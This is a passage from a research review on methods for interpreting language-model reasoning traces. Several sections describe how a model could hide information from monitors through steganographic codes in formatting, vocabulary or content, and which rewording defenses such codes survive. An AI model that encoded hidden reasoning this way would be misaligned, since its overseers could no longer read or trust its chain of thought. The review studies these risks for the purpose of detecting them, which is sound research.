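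They conclude that each direction is specific to its question, but the encoding could still be the same across questions. If a model always represents 408 in one direction and 71 in another, the useful direction will differ between a question that needs 408 and one that needs 71, and averaging the two directions will lose both numbers.

### Task representations that fade and return

A state can also remain readable while affecting the model only intermittently. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma 3 models series of worked examples, such as "Q: true A: false" for finding opposites. They took the hidden state at the colon just before an answer and copied it into a prompt without examples. On most simple tasks, this made the model perform the task on a new word.

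Copying states from other format tokens, such as the "Q" or the line break, mostly had no effect. But once the model had seen one full example, a probe could identify the task almost perfectly from nearly all of these tokens. A representation that could transfer the task to another prompt appeared just before each answer and faded in between. When the examples combined several tasks, the state at the colon restored only the first task. Representations of the later tasks formed at the commas before their answers.

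Successful probes at two positions therefore don't guarantee that the model can use the state the same way at both. The experiments used short lists of examples rather than reasoning traces, and the researchers copied one position and one layer at a time. A state with no effect by itself might still contribute in combination with others. On two counting tasks, for instance, even the state at the colon recovered less than half the accuracy the model reached with examples.

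### Stable encodings or new ones for each problem?

The best evidence for stable encodings concerns numbers. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) found that models represent numbers as combinations of waves. A wave that repeats every ten numbers, for example, has the same value for 7 and 17, so it can encode the last digit. Probes designed for this structure decoded numbers in ordinary sentences with over 80% accuracy in most layers of six models. In Llama 3.2 1B, a probe trained on one middle layer also worked on the others.

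Probes trained on ordinary sentences also worked on artificial math prompts, but probes trained on math prompts did poorly on ordinary sentences. This failure doesn't show that the model encodes numbers differently in the two kinds of text, because the first probes worked on both. It suggests that researchers should train probes on varied text. The study mostly covers numbers that appear in the text, which may differ from numbers that a model computes but doesn't write.

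Models use some of this structure to calculate. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, by Kantamneni and Tegmark, reports that three models represent numbers along a helix that affects their results in addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. A review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes an internal feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9. The feature was active when the model added 36 and 59, worked out citation years or filled in a spreadsheet.

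More abstract states seem less stable. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), Lampinen, Li and colleagues trained a probe to tell true from false answers in Gemma 3 27B. After the model read a conversation about whether AI systems are conscious, the probe still worked on basic science questions, but its readings reversed for questions about the model's own experience. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that truth probes trained on simple facts transferred poorly to counting and multistep arithmetic. *No Answer Needed* (2025) found that a probe trained on trivia to predict whether a model would answer correctly performed near chance on school math.

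If a probe's reading reverses, the model may have changed how it encodes truth, or it may encode truth as before but now treat a different answer as true in that conversation. Lampinen and colleagues made the probe robust to a prompt that told the model to give opposite answers, but this doesn't fully separate the two explanations. Arithmetic is useful here because the investigator can compute the correct state and check which state the model acts on.

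A model can also retrieve the same fact in several ways. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) describes three ways to find one member of a group in the text: by the group's position, by another member of the group, or by a direct pointer to the word itself. So even if a model encodes one of these the same way across problems, that encoding might not explain some of its answers.

Models can form new encodings within a single prompt, but they often use them poorly. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, arranged unrelated words on a hidden grid and gave open models a long sequence of words made by moving from neighbor to neighbor. The models' hidden states came to reflect the grid. The prompt then gave examples of a rule, such as "move two steps down", and the models had to apply it to another word. They reached at most about 40%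 accuracy on a 4 × 4 grid, although some exceeded 75% when the prompt described the grid explicitly.

The evidence suggests that models encode numbers and other common concepts the same way across problems, at least within one type of problem. Models learn these encodings from vast amounts of text, and a new code for each problem would be hard to use if the grid results are typical. The evidence doesn't justify assuming that a probe for truth, confidence or progress will work on a new type of problem. Consistency in other parts of the model also doesn't establish that encodings are consistent. For example, receiver heads recur across problems, but a head can read from the same kind of sentence every time even if the encoding of the sentence's content changes.

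### An experiment that could decide

The deciding experiment would move one value from one type of problem to another. Suppose a model adds the times 3:50, 1:45 and 4:40. The minutes add up to 135, so it writes 15 minutes, carries 2 and writes 10 hours. In a multiplication problem, 6 × 8 = 48 gives a carry of 4. If the model encodes carries the same way in both problems, and the investigator moves only the carry from the multiplication into the time problem, the model should write 12 hours.

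The model should compute the carry without writing it, because an identical written token would give both problems similar hidden states automatically. The investigator would learn the carry's directions from three sources and use each set to make the same change in the time problem:

| Where the directions come from | One code for all types | One code per type | New code for each problem |
|---|---|---|---|
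| Multiplications | 12 hours | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| Other time problems | 12 hours | 12 hours | 10 hours |
| Copies of this problem with different carries | 12 hours | 12 hours | 12 hours |

Changing the hidden state along random directions should leave the answer at 10. Replacing the whole hidden state with one from a copy of the time problem that has a carry of 4 should change the answer to 12. If it doesn't become 12, the model isn't using the carry at that position, and the investigator has to test other positions before concluding anything about the code. None of these studies made such a swap between different types of problem in written reasoning, so it is still unknown whether a general model uses one code for all of them.

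## Testing whether the ordinary meaning of the text carries the information

An encoding can be the same in every problem and still differ from what the words mean to a reader. The function in the shifted Catalan example, for instance, writes every number ten too high. A language model that did something similar would be using encoded reasoning. If its text also looked normal, the code would be a form of steganography, which means hiding information in something that seems innocent.

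Researchers look for such codes mainly by rewording a trace or by giving it to another reader, and the two tests can disagree. Spelling out 11, 11, 12, 15, 24 as words would leave the function's code intact. But another reader who applied the usual formula to those numbers would get 1,002 as the next number instead of 52.

### Rewording the trace

If a model uses the ordinary meaning of its text, a version with the same meaning and different wording should serve it equally well. Lanham and colleagues found that paraphrasing short traces barely reduced accuracy. In 2025, Roger, a researcher at Anthropic, ran a larger test on the traces of a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The worry was that the model had learned during reinforcement learning to store information in details that don't affect meaning, such as the style of a list. The test had three steps:

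1. Collect 10,000 traces in which an early version of the model solved a math problem correctly.
2. Have another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reword them in a standard style.
3. Train one copy of the base model, from before it learned to reason, on the original traces and another copy on the reworded ones.

The two copies had about the same accuracy on MATH problems. Models that Roger trained on empty traces or on counting to 3,000 did poorly, so the problems required written reasoning. Rewording the traces in smaller pieces made their style less uniform and gave slightly lower accuracy.

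In the discussion of these results, Roger gave a rough upper bound on how much a code could contribute. From the reworded traces, it seemed safe to assume that rewording had broken at least a fifth of any link between wording and meaning. A code could then account for at most five times the gap between the two copies, or about 7 percentage points, while leaving out the reasoning lowered performance by more than 50. If the gap had been 5 points, a code could have contributed up to 25 points on the same assumption, about half the benefit of reasoning.

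The one-fifth figure is a judgment from reading examples. The bound also treats the damage as proportional, but a code that repeats its information could lose a fifth of its signals and still work. Roger also acknowledged that a small amount of readable reasoning might supply most of the 50 points.

This test shows what a newly trained copy can do with reworded text, but not how the original model used its own text. A more direct test would reword each paragraph as the model writes, so that the model never reads its own wording. In exploratory runs, asking the model to split its thoughts into separate blocks lowered accuracy by 7 points, even without rewording. Investigators should therefore compare reworded blocks with unchanged ones, and could first train the model to write in blocks.

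### Signals that survive rewording

In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) tested whether rewording removes a code. They planted six known signals, one at a time, in summaries of loan applications. Each signal revealed the applicant's nationality, which determined the correct decision. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to decide from the summary alone. It was always right with the signal, while the financial facts alone would have allowed only about 70% accuracy.

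The untrained version of the same model then reworded the summaries, using either a mild prompt adapted from Roger's or a strong one with instructions to disrupt formatting, word choice and sentence structure. The table shows how often the trained model still made the right decision.

| Where the signal was | Original | Mild rewording | Strong rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting (first signal) | 100% | 100% | 61% |
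| Formatting (second signal) | 100% | 96% | 74% |
| Vocabulary | 100% | 84% | 38% |
| Sentence structure | 100% | 50% | 52% |
| Content (first signal) | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Content (second signal) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Mild rewording fully removed only the signal in sentence structure. The signals in the content survived both mild and strong rewording, as they should if the rewording is faithful. The 38% for vocabulary is below chance, so strong rewording may have partly reversed that signal. If so, a newly trained model could learn the reversed signal.

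Strong rewording also damaged the meaning. A language model that compared the versions found altered content in 16% of the summaries after strong rewording and 3% after mild rewording. In one case, annual expenses became monthly expenses with the same figure. Strong rewording had a smaller effect on decisions, lowering another model's accuracy from 69% to 66% on summaries without any planted signal.

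Anwar and colleagues conclude that either outcome of Roger's test is ambiguous. Equal accuracy could mean that there was no code or that the code survived the rewording. Lower accuracy could mean that the rewording removed a code or that it damaged the reasoning. They add that the base model might fail to learn a code from the training traces, which would also hide the code.

These results weaken Roger's bound, because mild rewording left both formatting signals almost untouched. They don't show that Claude's traces contained a code, because the researchers planted the signals. The researchers also used a different model for the rewording and chose loan summaries, which offer more ways to hide a signal in the content than math does. But even in math, the order in which a trace tries two methods could be a signal. Roger's result seems like decent evidence against fragile codes in the wording,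 weaker evidence against codes in the formatting, and no evidence against codes in the content. According to Anwar and colleagues, Anthropic also used the test on Claude Opus 4.6, and no other leading developer had published a test for encoded reasoning.

### Comparing what two readers can extract

Anwar and colleagues propose measuring how much a trace helps two different readers. One is the model that wrote it, and the other is a model of similar ability that doesn't know the code. Both answer the same question immediately, with and without the trace. A reader's gain is the difference in accuracy, and

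gap = model's gain − outside reader's gain.

Dividing the gap by the model's gain gives the share of the benefit that only the model can get. This normalized gap is 0 if both readers gain equally and 1 if the outside reader gains nothing.

In one test, models tracked a coin through a series of flips, and the researchers had trained some of them to write code words for heads and tails. One model gained 52 percentage points from its own traces. A reader that knew half of its code words gained 37 points, so the normalized gap was 1 − 37/52 ≈ 0.29. For a reader that knew none of them, the gap was 0.92. In a similar test, giving the outside reader more time to reason narrowed the gap, because the reader often worked out what the code words meant.

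All six loan signals produced a gap, ranging from 27 to 52 points. The largest gap was partly an error, because the outside reader did badly on summaries written in an unfamiliar style. When it first restated them in its own style, the gap fell to about 35 points. A gap can also reflect a difference in ability between the reader and the model. A weaker reader may miss information that the text states plainly, or it may gain more from the text than the model does because it knew less to begin with, so it makes sense to use several outside readers.

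The gap also depends on the task. When Anwar and colleagues put the words of a trace into a cipher but left the numbers readable, the gap for predicting answers to math and exam questions stayed near zero. The numbers were evidently enough, which fits Zhu and colleagues' finding that a model could learn multiplication from traces without words. The gap rose sharply when the task was to detect remarks about being tested, which Anwar and colleagues had inserted into some traces.

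If the trace states the final answer, both readers can copy it, and the gap between them will be near zero whatever else the text contains. To avoid this, the investigator should cut the trace early and ask both readers for the next intermediate value.

A code can also be readable by anyone. In another loan experiment, reinforcement learning taught a model to convey the decision through the tone of its summary. The original model, without this training, predicted the decision from the summary as well as the trained model did (88%). Anwar and colleagues note that in an earlier study of the same task, a readable code became private after much more training. An investigator who tests only an early version of a model could miss that change.

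### Giving one model's reasoning to others

A simpler test is to give a trace to other models and see whether they reach the same answer. Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, did this with five open reasoning models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They replaced one model's reasoning with another's. Because the model receiving the reasoning could copy a stated answer, they first had a language model remove any answers it found.

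On 100 questions from MedCalc-Bench, which asks for clinical values based on a patient's notes, the models agreed 25% of the time without any reasoning and up to 66% of the time with shared reasoning. On a second task, describing the rule behind a set of examples, agreement rose only from 54% to 62%. The cases where models agreed on a wrong answer are particularly useful, because capable models often agree on correct answers anyway but are unlikely to make the same mistake unless they follow the same text.

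The accuracy figures for MedCalc-Bench support this. OpenThinker-7B scored 18% without reasoning, 24% with its own reasoning and 44% with reasoning from GPT-OSS-20B. GPT-OSS-20B scored 43% with its own reasoning, so the smaller model used the text about as well as the model that generated it. Poor reasoning also carried over, as GPT-OSS-20B fell to 24% when it received reasoning from a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

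GPT-OSS-20B scored 45% without any reasoning, so it probably didn't need its own text on these questions. The text contained information that another model could use, but the experiment doesn't show that GPT-OSS-20B used it. Removing the stated answer may also leave numbers that make the last step almost automatic. At least three of the five models are versions of Qwen and might share traits that other models lack, although text from OpenAI's GPT-OSS also helped them.

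Pal and colleagues also tested the effect of reinforcement learning, the stage at which a private code could most easily develop, because the training rewards correct answers whatever the text contains. They trained two small models this way on MedCalc-Bench. After the training, agreement among other models that read the reasoning rose from 11% to 39% for one trained model and from 25% to 46% for the other. In these models, at least, the training made the text easier for other models to use.

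### Training on traces from the wrong problem

If traces help a model through their meaning, training it on irrelevant traces should not help. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested this on mazes. They trained a model of about 380 million parameters from scratch to find a path through a 30 × 30 grid. The training data included a trace before each solution. The trace recorded each square as A*, a standard search algorithm, considered it. For another model, they swapped the traces so that each maze came with the trace from a different maze.

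They later repeated the experiment with Qwen3-8B, a general model already trained on ordinary text. The table shows how often the models found a valid path in the type of maze they trained on and in a type with longer corridors.

| Training data | Small model, same type | Small model, long corridors | Qwen3-8B, same type | Qwen3-8B, long corridors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions only | 10.0% | 0.0% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
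| Correct traces | 79.9% | 54.0% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Swapped traces | 83.3% | 52.6% | 98.0% | 76.6% |

For the small model, swapped traces, which record a search through the wrong maze, worked about as well as correct ones and far better than none. When the researchers trained on a more open type of maze, swapped traces did much better than correct ones (89% versus 56%). The ordinary meaning of a swapped trace can't help the model, so something else about the text must help.

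The source of this benefit is unknown. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), a position paper from the same group, suggests that the model may benefit from having a consistent pattern to fit. The extra positions may also let it do hidden computation, as filler tokens can. Training a model on rows of dots of the same length as the original text would help distinguish these explanations.

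The result shows that a model can benefit from traces without using their meaning, but not that ordinary models ignore the meaning of theirs. Swapping removed every connection between the text and the maze, so relying on the text's meaning could not help the model find a path, whereas it can help a model that trains on correct traces. Of the small model's correct paths on the mazes it trained on, 98% came after an error-free search record, although this doesn't prove that the model used the record.

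Qwen3-8B is closer to the models that people use, and its results differ. Training on correct traces led to higher accuracy than training on swapped ones on all five types of maze, by 23 points on long corridors. Swapped traces did worse than no traces on four of the five, though sometimes only slightly. Valmeekam and colleagues consider these results broadly consistent with the others, because training on swapped traces raised accuracy far above the untrained model's 1.3%. But training on solutions alone did the same, so the model may only have needed to learn the task and the answer format. The model hardly needed a trace on most of these mazes, which limits what the comparison can show.

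The findings on reinforcement learning are more concerning. When Valmeekam and colleagues rewarded one of their small models only for correct paths, its accuracy rose from 56% to 89%, but the share of correct paths with an error-free trace fell from 81% to 43%. One wrong step in a trace of thousands of tokens is enough to fail this test, so a trace that fails could still be mostly accurate. Even so, rewarding answers doesn't guarantee that the text stays correct. The models that Pal and colleagues trained may have behaved differently because they had already learned from human writing, while the maze model had learned only from search records.

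### Traces that are hard to read

A model might also write text that nobody can follow. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) reported this for DeepSeek-R1, but at least part of the effect came from how one company set up the model on its servers. In *r1 cot illegibility revisited*, nostalgebraist repeated the experiment with the same code but another company's servers. DeepSeek-R1 answered 100 GPQA-Diamond questions three times each, without seeing the answer options, and GPT-4o scored how hard each trace was to read.

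| | Original run | Repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Traces scoring 7 or higher | 20% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 37% | 41% |
| Wrong answers | 40% | 29% |

No trace in the repeat scored above 5. On the questions whose original traces were least readable, 78% of the original answers were wrong, compared with 48% in the repeat. The unreadable text was therefore more likely a sign of a damaged model than of an efficient private language. Jose largely accepted the criticism but pointed out that unreadable text could still help a model somewhat, even if readable text would help more.

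An investigator could test whether the unreadable part of a trace is useful by making the model answer just before that part begins. If accuracy falls, the unreadable part was useful. The investigator could then resample from the same point, keeping only readable continuations, to see whether readable text works as well.

The evidence is stronger for some OpenAI models. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* reports that researchers have observed illegible reasoning in these models but have found it hard to reproduce in open ones. Anwar and colleagues show a trace from OpenAI's o3 with strange word choices and say that it could be either encoded reasoning or harmless. Odd phrases may be useless leftovers from training. A language model that scores readability can't determine which explanation is right, because it may give a low score to reasoning that is merely difficult, and it can't detect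 a code that looks like normal text. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, argue that researchers should assess traces by how they affect weaker models that read them, rather than by appearance alone.

More recent tests have looked at how much models can keep out of their text. Tests that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran before models' release suggest that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). In the technical report on these tests, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

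According to a Chinese news report on the tests, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, math problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Researchers will therefore need harder questions to study the text of such a model.

Recent models were also better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but they still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* treats this kind of limit as reassuring. In the studies that Anwar and colleagues review, models could reason in simple codes on request but likewise did worse as the text became longer or more complex. A code that a model has to maintain on purpose would therefore probably break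 down on long traces. But these results are only weak evidence against a code that developed gradually during training, because such a code wouldn't depend on following instructions.

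## Applying several methods to one trace

Bogdan and colleagues applied resampling, receiver heads and attention suppression to the same trace, the one about how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Four binary digits for each of the five base-16 digits would make 20, but that counts a leading zero:

0110 0110 0110 0110 0110 → 110 0110 0110 0110 0110

Without it, the answer is 3 + 4 × 4 = 19.

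R1-Distill-Qwen-14B took a longer route. After getting 20 at sentence 8, it decided at sentence 12 to check this, either by converting the number or by looking for a leading zero, and at sentence 13 it proposed converting to decimal:

6 × 65,536 + 6 × 4,096 + 6 × 256 + 6 × 16 + 6 = 419,430

This number lies between 2¹⁸ = 262,144 and 2¹⁹ = 524,288, so it has 19 binary digits, as the model wrote at sentence 41. The model then wrote that this conflicted with 20, repeated the calculation, and suggested at sentence 66 that leading zeros don't count. It returned to 20 two sentences later, and sentence 71 was a question about which answer was correct. The rollouts did not all end in 19 until after sentence 73, even though the model had written the correct answer at sentence 41.

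### The same sentences under three methods

The table shows what the researchers highlighted with each method. A dash means they didn't single out the sentence, not that it scored zero.

| Sentence | Content | Resampling | Receiver heads | Attention suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Decides to check, mentions a leading zero | End of a decline in accuracy | – | Affects 43 and 66 |
| 13 | Proposes converting to decimal | Highest score in the trace | – | – |
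| 20 | Starts computing the terms | – | Peak | – |
| 32 | Reaches 419,430 | – | – | Affects 46 and 59 |
| 34 | Recalls a formula for the number of bits | – | Peak | – |
| 42–43 | Compares 20 with 19 | – | Peak at 42 | 43 affects 65 |
| 46 | Decides to recheck | – | Peak | Depends on 32 |
| 59 | Accepts the recalculation | – | Peak | Depends on 32 |
| 64–66 | Asks why the results differ and explains it | – | Peak at 64 | 66 depends on 12 |

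Resampling picks out sentence 13 because other sentences at that point often led to the answer 20. Bogdan and colleagues list five alternatives. Two, which proposed converting to decimal or converting step by step, led to the correct answer. The other three led to wrong answers, including one that began by writing the first digit as 0110, even though this shows the extra zero. These are single rollouts, so they illustrate the score but don't show how often each alternative succeeds.

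Sentence 13 has no notable link under attention suppression. This makes sense because once the model has done the conversion, it can use the results in later sentences and no longer needs the plan.

For research on stored state, the most interesting link is from sentence 12 to sentence 66. Sentence 12 is the only place before sentence 66 that mentions leading zeros. The model wrote down the correct explanation as a passing possibility, worked through a long calculation, and returned to the idea 54 sentences later. The text seems to have stored a hypothesis that the model hadn't yet tested. A weaker explanation is that mentioning "leading zero" once makes the model more likely to write the phrase again, whether or not it uses the idea.

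The links are also easy to overinterpret. The 74 sentences up to this point form 2,701 pairs, and the researchers discuss five of them. All five make sense, but someone who knows the story could probably make sense of many others. The evidence would be more convincing if a reader predicted the links from the text before seeing the scores.

None of the three methods shows whether the model used 419,430 as a number. Value replacement could test this. If the investigator changes the first product from 393,216 to 193,216 and lets the model continue, the sum should be 219,430, which has 18 binary digits. An edit that led to 20 would be a poor test, because the model had already reached 20 by another route. The model may recalculate the product later, as it did in the original trace, so the investigator should record both its first and last answers.

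### How closely the methods agree

To compare suppression with resampling across all 20 traces, Bogdan and colleagues computed a resampling score for each pair of sentences. The score is the share of rollouts that contain something similar to the later sentence when the earlier one is kept, minus the share when the model resamples from the earlier one onward.

In one trace, the model works out how many more 4s than 8s appear in the page numbers of a book with pages numbered 1 to 488. It missed a 4 in the units place, so it got 187 − 98 = 89 instead of 90. Writing 89 raised the chance of the next sentence, "Wait, that seems quite a large difference", by 24 percentage points. That sentence raised the chance that the model would start checking its work by 32 points.

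The correlations between methods are positive but low. The last column below shows how often, given these correlations, two methods would agree on which of two randomly chosen items has the larger effect (50% by chance), assuming the scores are roughly normally distributed.

| Comparison | Rank correlation | Same order |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression and resampling, all pairs | 0.20 | 57% |
| Suppression and resampling, fewer than five sentences apart | 0.34 | 62% |
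| Receiver-head scores and resampling | 0.22 | 57% |

The correlation between receiver-head scores and resampling was positive in 18 of the 20 traces, but it is too low for one method to replace another.

Noise probably explains part of the gap. With 100 rollouts on each side, the difference between two shares near 50% has a standard error of 7 percentage points, and one of the effects that the researchers describe as sizeable is only 6 points. Most pairs of sentences probably have smaller effects than that, so their ranking is largely random. Suppression scores come from a fixed text and contain no sampling noise. As a rough rule,

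true correlation ≈ observed correlation / √r,

where r is the correlation between two independent runs of the resampling. If r were 0.3, the observed 0.20 would correspond to about 0.37. Repeating the rollouts would give the actual value of r, and any study that compares methods should report it. It may well be low, since Du and colleagues found that most single steps flagged with half of their rollouts were not flagged with the other half.

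The methods also measure different things. Suppression keeps the text fixed, while resampling lets it change, so a plan that the model has already carried out can score low under suppression and high under resampling. Sentence 13 is an example, and running more rollouts would not remove the difference.

Some of the agreement may come from distance alone. Wei and colleagues found that influence falls steeply over the first few steps. If both scores fall this way, they will correlate even if they differ on which sentences matter at any given distance. The 0.34 figure for nearby sentences covers the range where the fall is steepest. Comparing only pairs the same distance apart would remove this effect.

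The methods agree more on averages for each type of sentence than on scores for single sentences. Plans and expressions of uncertainty, for example, rank high with both resampling and receiver heads. Self-checks are an exception, because they get a lot of attention but have low counterfactual importance. They tend to come in the second half of a trace, when the answer is often nearly decided, so a check can affect later sentences without changing the answer.

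These figures show that the methods overlap, but they don't validate any one of them. This matters for later work that relies on the method that needs the least compute. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026), for example, treats sentences with high receiver-head scores as "thought anchors", Bogdan and colleagues' term for sentences with an outsized influence. Under the same assumption as in the table, resampling only the 20% of sentences with the highest receiver-head scores would find about a third of the most influential 10%, compared with a fifth if the sentences were chosen at random.

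### What the methods cost

The cost of resampling is easy to estimate. With n sentences, R rollouts per sentence and a trace of L tokens, of which half remain on average, the model has to generate

n · R · L/2 tokens.

With 100 rollouts per sentence, a trace of 144 sentences and 4,200 tokens requires 30 million generated tokens, and 20 such traces require about 600 million. With 392 rollouts per sentence, enough to detect a 10-point shift at a single step, one trace would require about 119 million.

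Leave-one-out scoring of the same trace takes 145 forward passes, or about 600,000 tokens. The proportion of time saved is larger than the proportion of tokens saved, because a model can read a whole text in parallel but has to generate tokens one after another.

Checking the scores can take more passes through the model than computing them. Wei and colleagues' perturbation curves require a separate series of removals for every output unit. With 10 prompt units and 100 output units, removing up to 20% of the earlier units takes about 1,200 passes, compared with 111 to compute the scores.

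Gradients are another low-compute option for an investigator with access to the weights, since one backward pass gives the influence of all earlier steps on a chosen one. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) compares three versions by how small a core of important steps each isolates in solutions to math problems. Integrated gradients did slightly better than plain gradients but took much more compute, so the paper uses plain gradients for its other experiments.

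Because few steps change the answer much, an investigator can save compute by first resampling at every tenth sentence, then narrowing down any interval over which the share of answers shifts. In the hexadecimal trace, points at sentences 10 and 20 would bracket the jump at sentence 13. For a trace of 144 sentences with one such jump, this takes about 1,900 rollouts and under 5 million tokens. It misses changes that reverse within ten sentences.

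### Choosing a method

The common division into black-box and white-box methods is too coarse for choosing a method. Wei and colleagues call AttriCoT a black-box method, but it needs log probabilities, which they define as white-box access. The table uses three levels of access instead. Its figures are for a trace of 144 sentences and 4,200 tokens.

| Question | Method | Access | Approximate cost |
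|---|---|---|---|
| When does the answer become available? | Forced answering | Text only | 144 short answers per sample |
| Which sentence changed the course of the trace? | Resampling | Text only | 14,400 rollouts |
| Does the model use a written value as the text suggests? | Value replacement with two control conditions | Text only | 300 rollouts per value |
| Does the ordinary meaning carry the information? | Rewording, or a second reader | Text only | 100 rollouts per version |
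| Which earlier units made this one likely? | Leave-one-out | Log probabilities | 145 passes |
| Which later sentences depend on reading this one? | Attention suppression | Full weights | 145 passes |
| Which sentences are worth a first look? | Receiver-head scores | Full weights | 1 pass |
| What did one chosen step rely on? | Gradients | Full weights | 1 forward and 1 backward pass |
| What do the hidden states at one position contain? | Lens or trained probe | Full weights | 1 pass, plus thousands of labeled states for a probe |
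| Which position supplied a value? | Activation patching | Full weights | 1 pass per group of positions and layers |

"Text only" still requires a service that shows the full reasoning and continues a partial trace supplied by the investigator. None of these methods will work properly if the service shows only a summary. Leave-one-out also requires the service to report log probabilities for text the investigator supplies, not just for text the model generates.

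Investigators should decide what they want to learn before they set a budget. Leave-one-out won't show where the model changed course, however many units it covers. A full set of rollouts would mostly be wasted if the question is which written number a later line depends on.

### What to report

Two studies can both claim to measure the importance of a reasoning step and still have measured different things. For others to judge a result, the investigator should state the following:

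- The unit, and how the text was split. The choice affects the size of the scores as well as their location. In Wei and colleagues' results for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the average score was 0.23 on school math and 0.05 on graduate-level science, where traces have more units, so raw scores from short and long traces aren't comparable.
- What replaced the unit. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) describes replacing a step with a corrupted one, regenerating the rest, and counting how often a correct trace then fails. A routine calculation can score high on this test, because a wrong number does damage, and low under resampling, because the model nearly always writes the right number. With resampling, the investigator should also say whether the removed content could return later, since Macar and colleagues found that it often does.
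- The exact formula, preferably with the code. Wei and colleagues noticed that Bogdan and colleagues' paper takes the logarithm of the KL divergence in attention suppression but their code doesn't. On school math problems with Qwen3-8B, this choice alone changed the area under the perturbation curve from 99 to 161.
- The number of rollouts at each point, how many passed any filter, and the sampling settings. Bogdan and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.6 and Du and colleagues at 1.0. A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more common, so the same sentence could get a different score.
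- The controls, and which traces were left out. Du and colleagues simulated series with no real change and adjusted their method until at most 2% of them produced a false jump. They also dropped thinking-mode traces of more than 600 steps, which left 81%. Wei and colleagues dropped logic puzzles that any of their four models failed to finish. Such exclusions are reasonable, but they remove the longest traces, where a model may have the most to store.
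- Whether the claim is about one trace or a distribution. "Sentence 66 depended on sentence 12" is a claim about a single text, and suppression or leave-one-out can support it. "Proposing a decimal conversion makes this model more likely to answer 19" is about what the model would do across many continuations, and needs resampling. Macar and colleagues argue that a single trace is never enough to understand a model's reasoning. That seems too strong for stored state, because whether one line used the number in another is a question about that trace. But 100 rollouts from sentence 13 all share the same first 13 sentences, so a claim about how the model usually solves the problem needs many traces sampled from the question itself.
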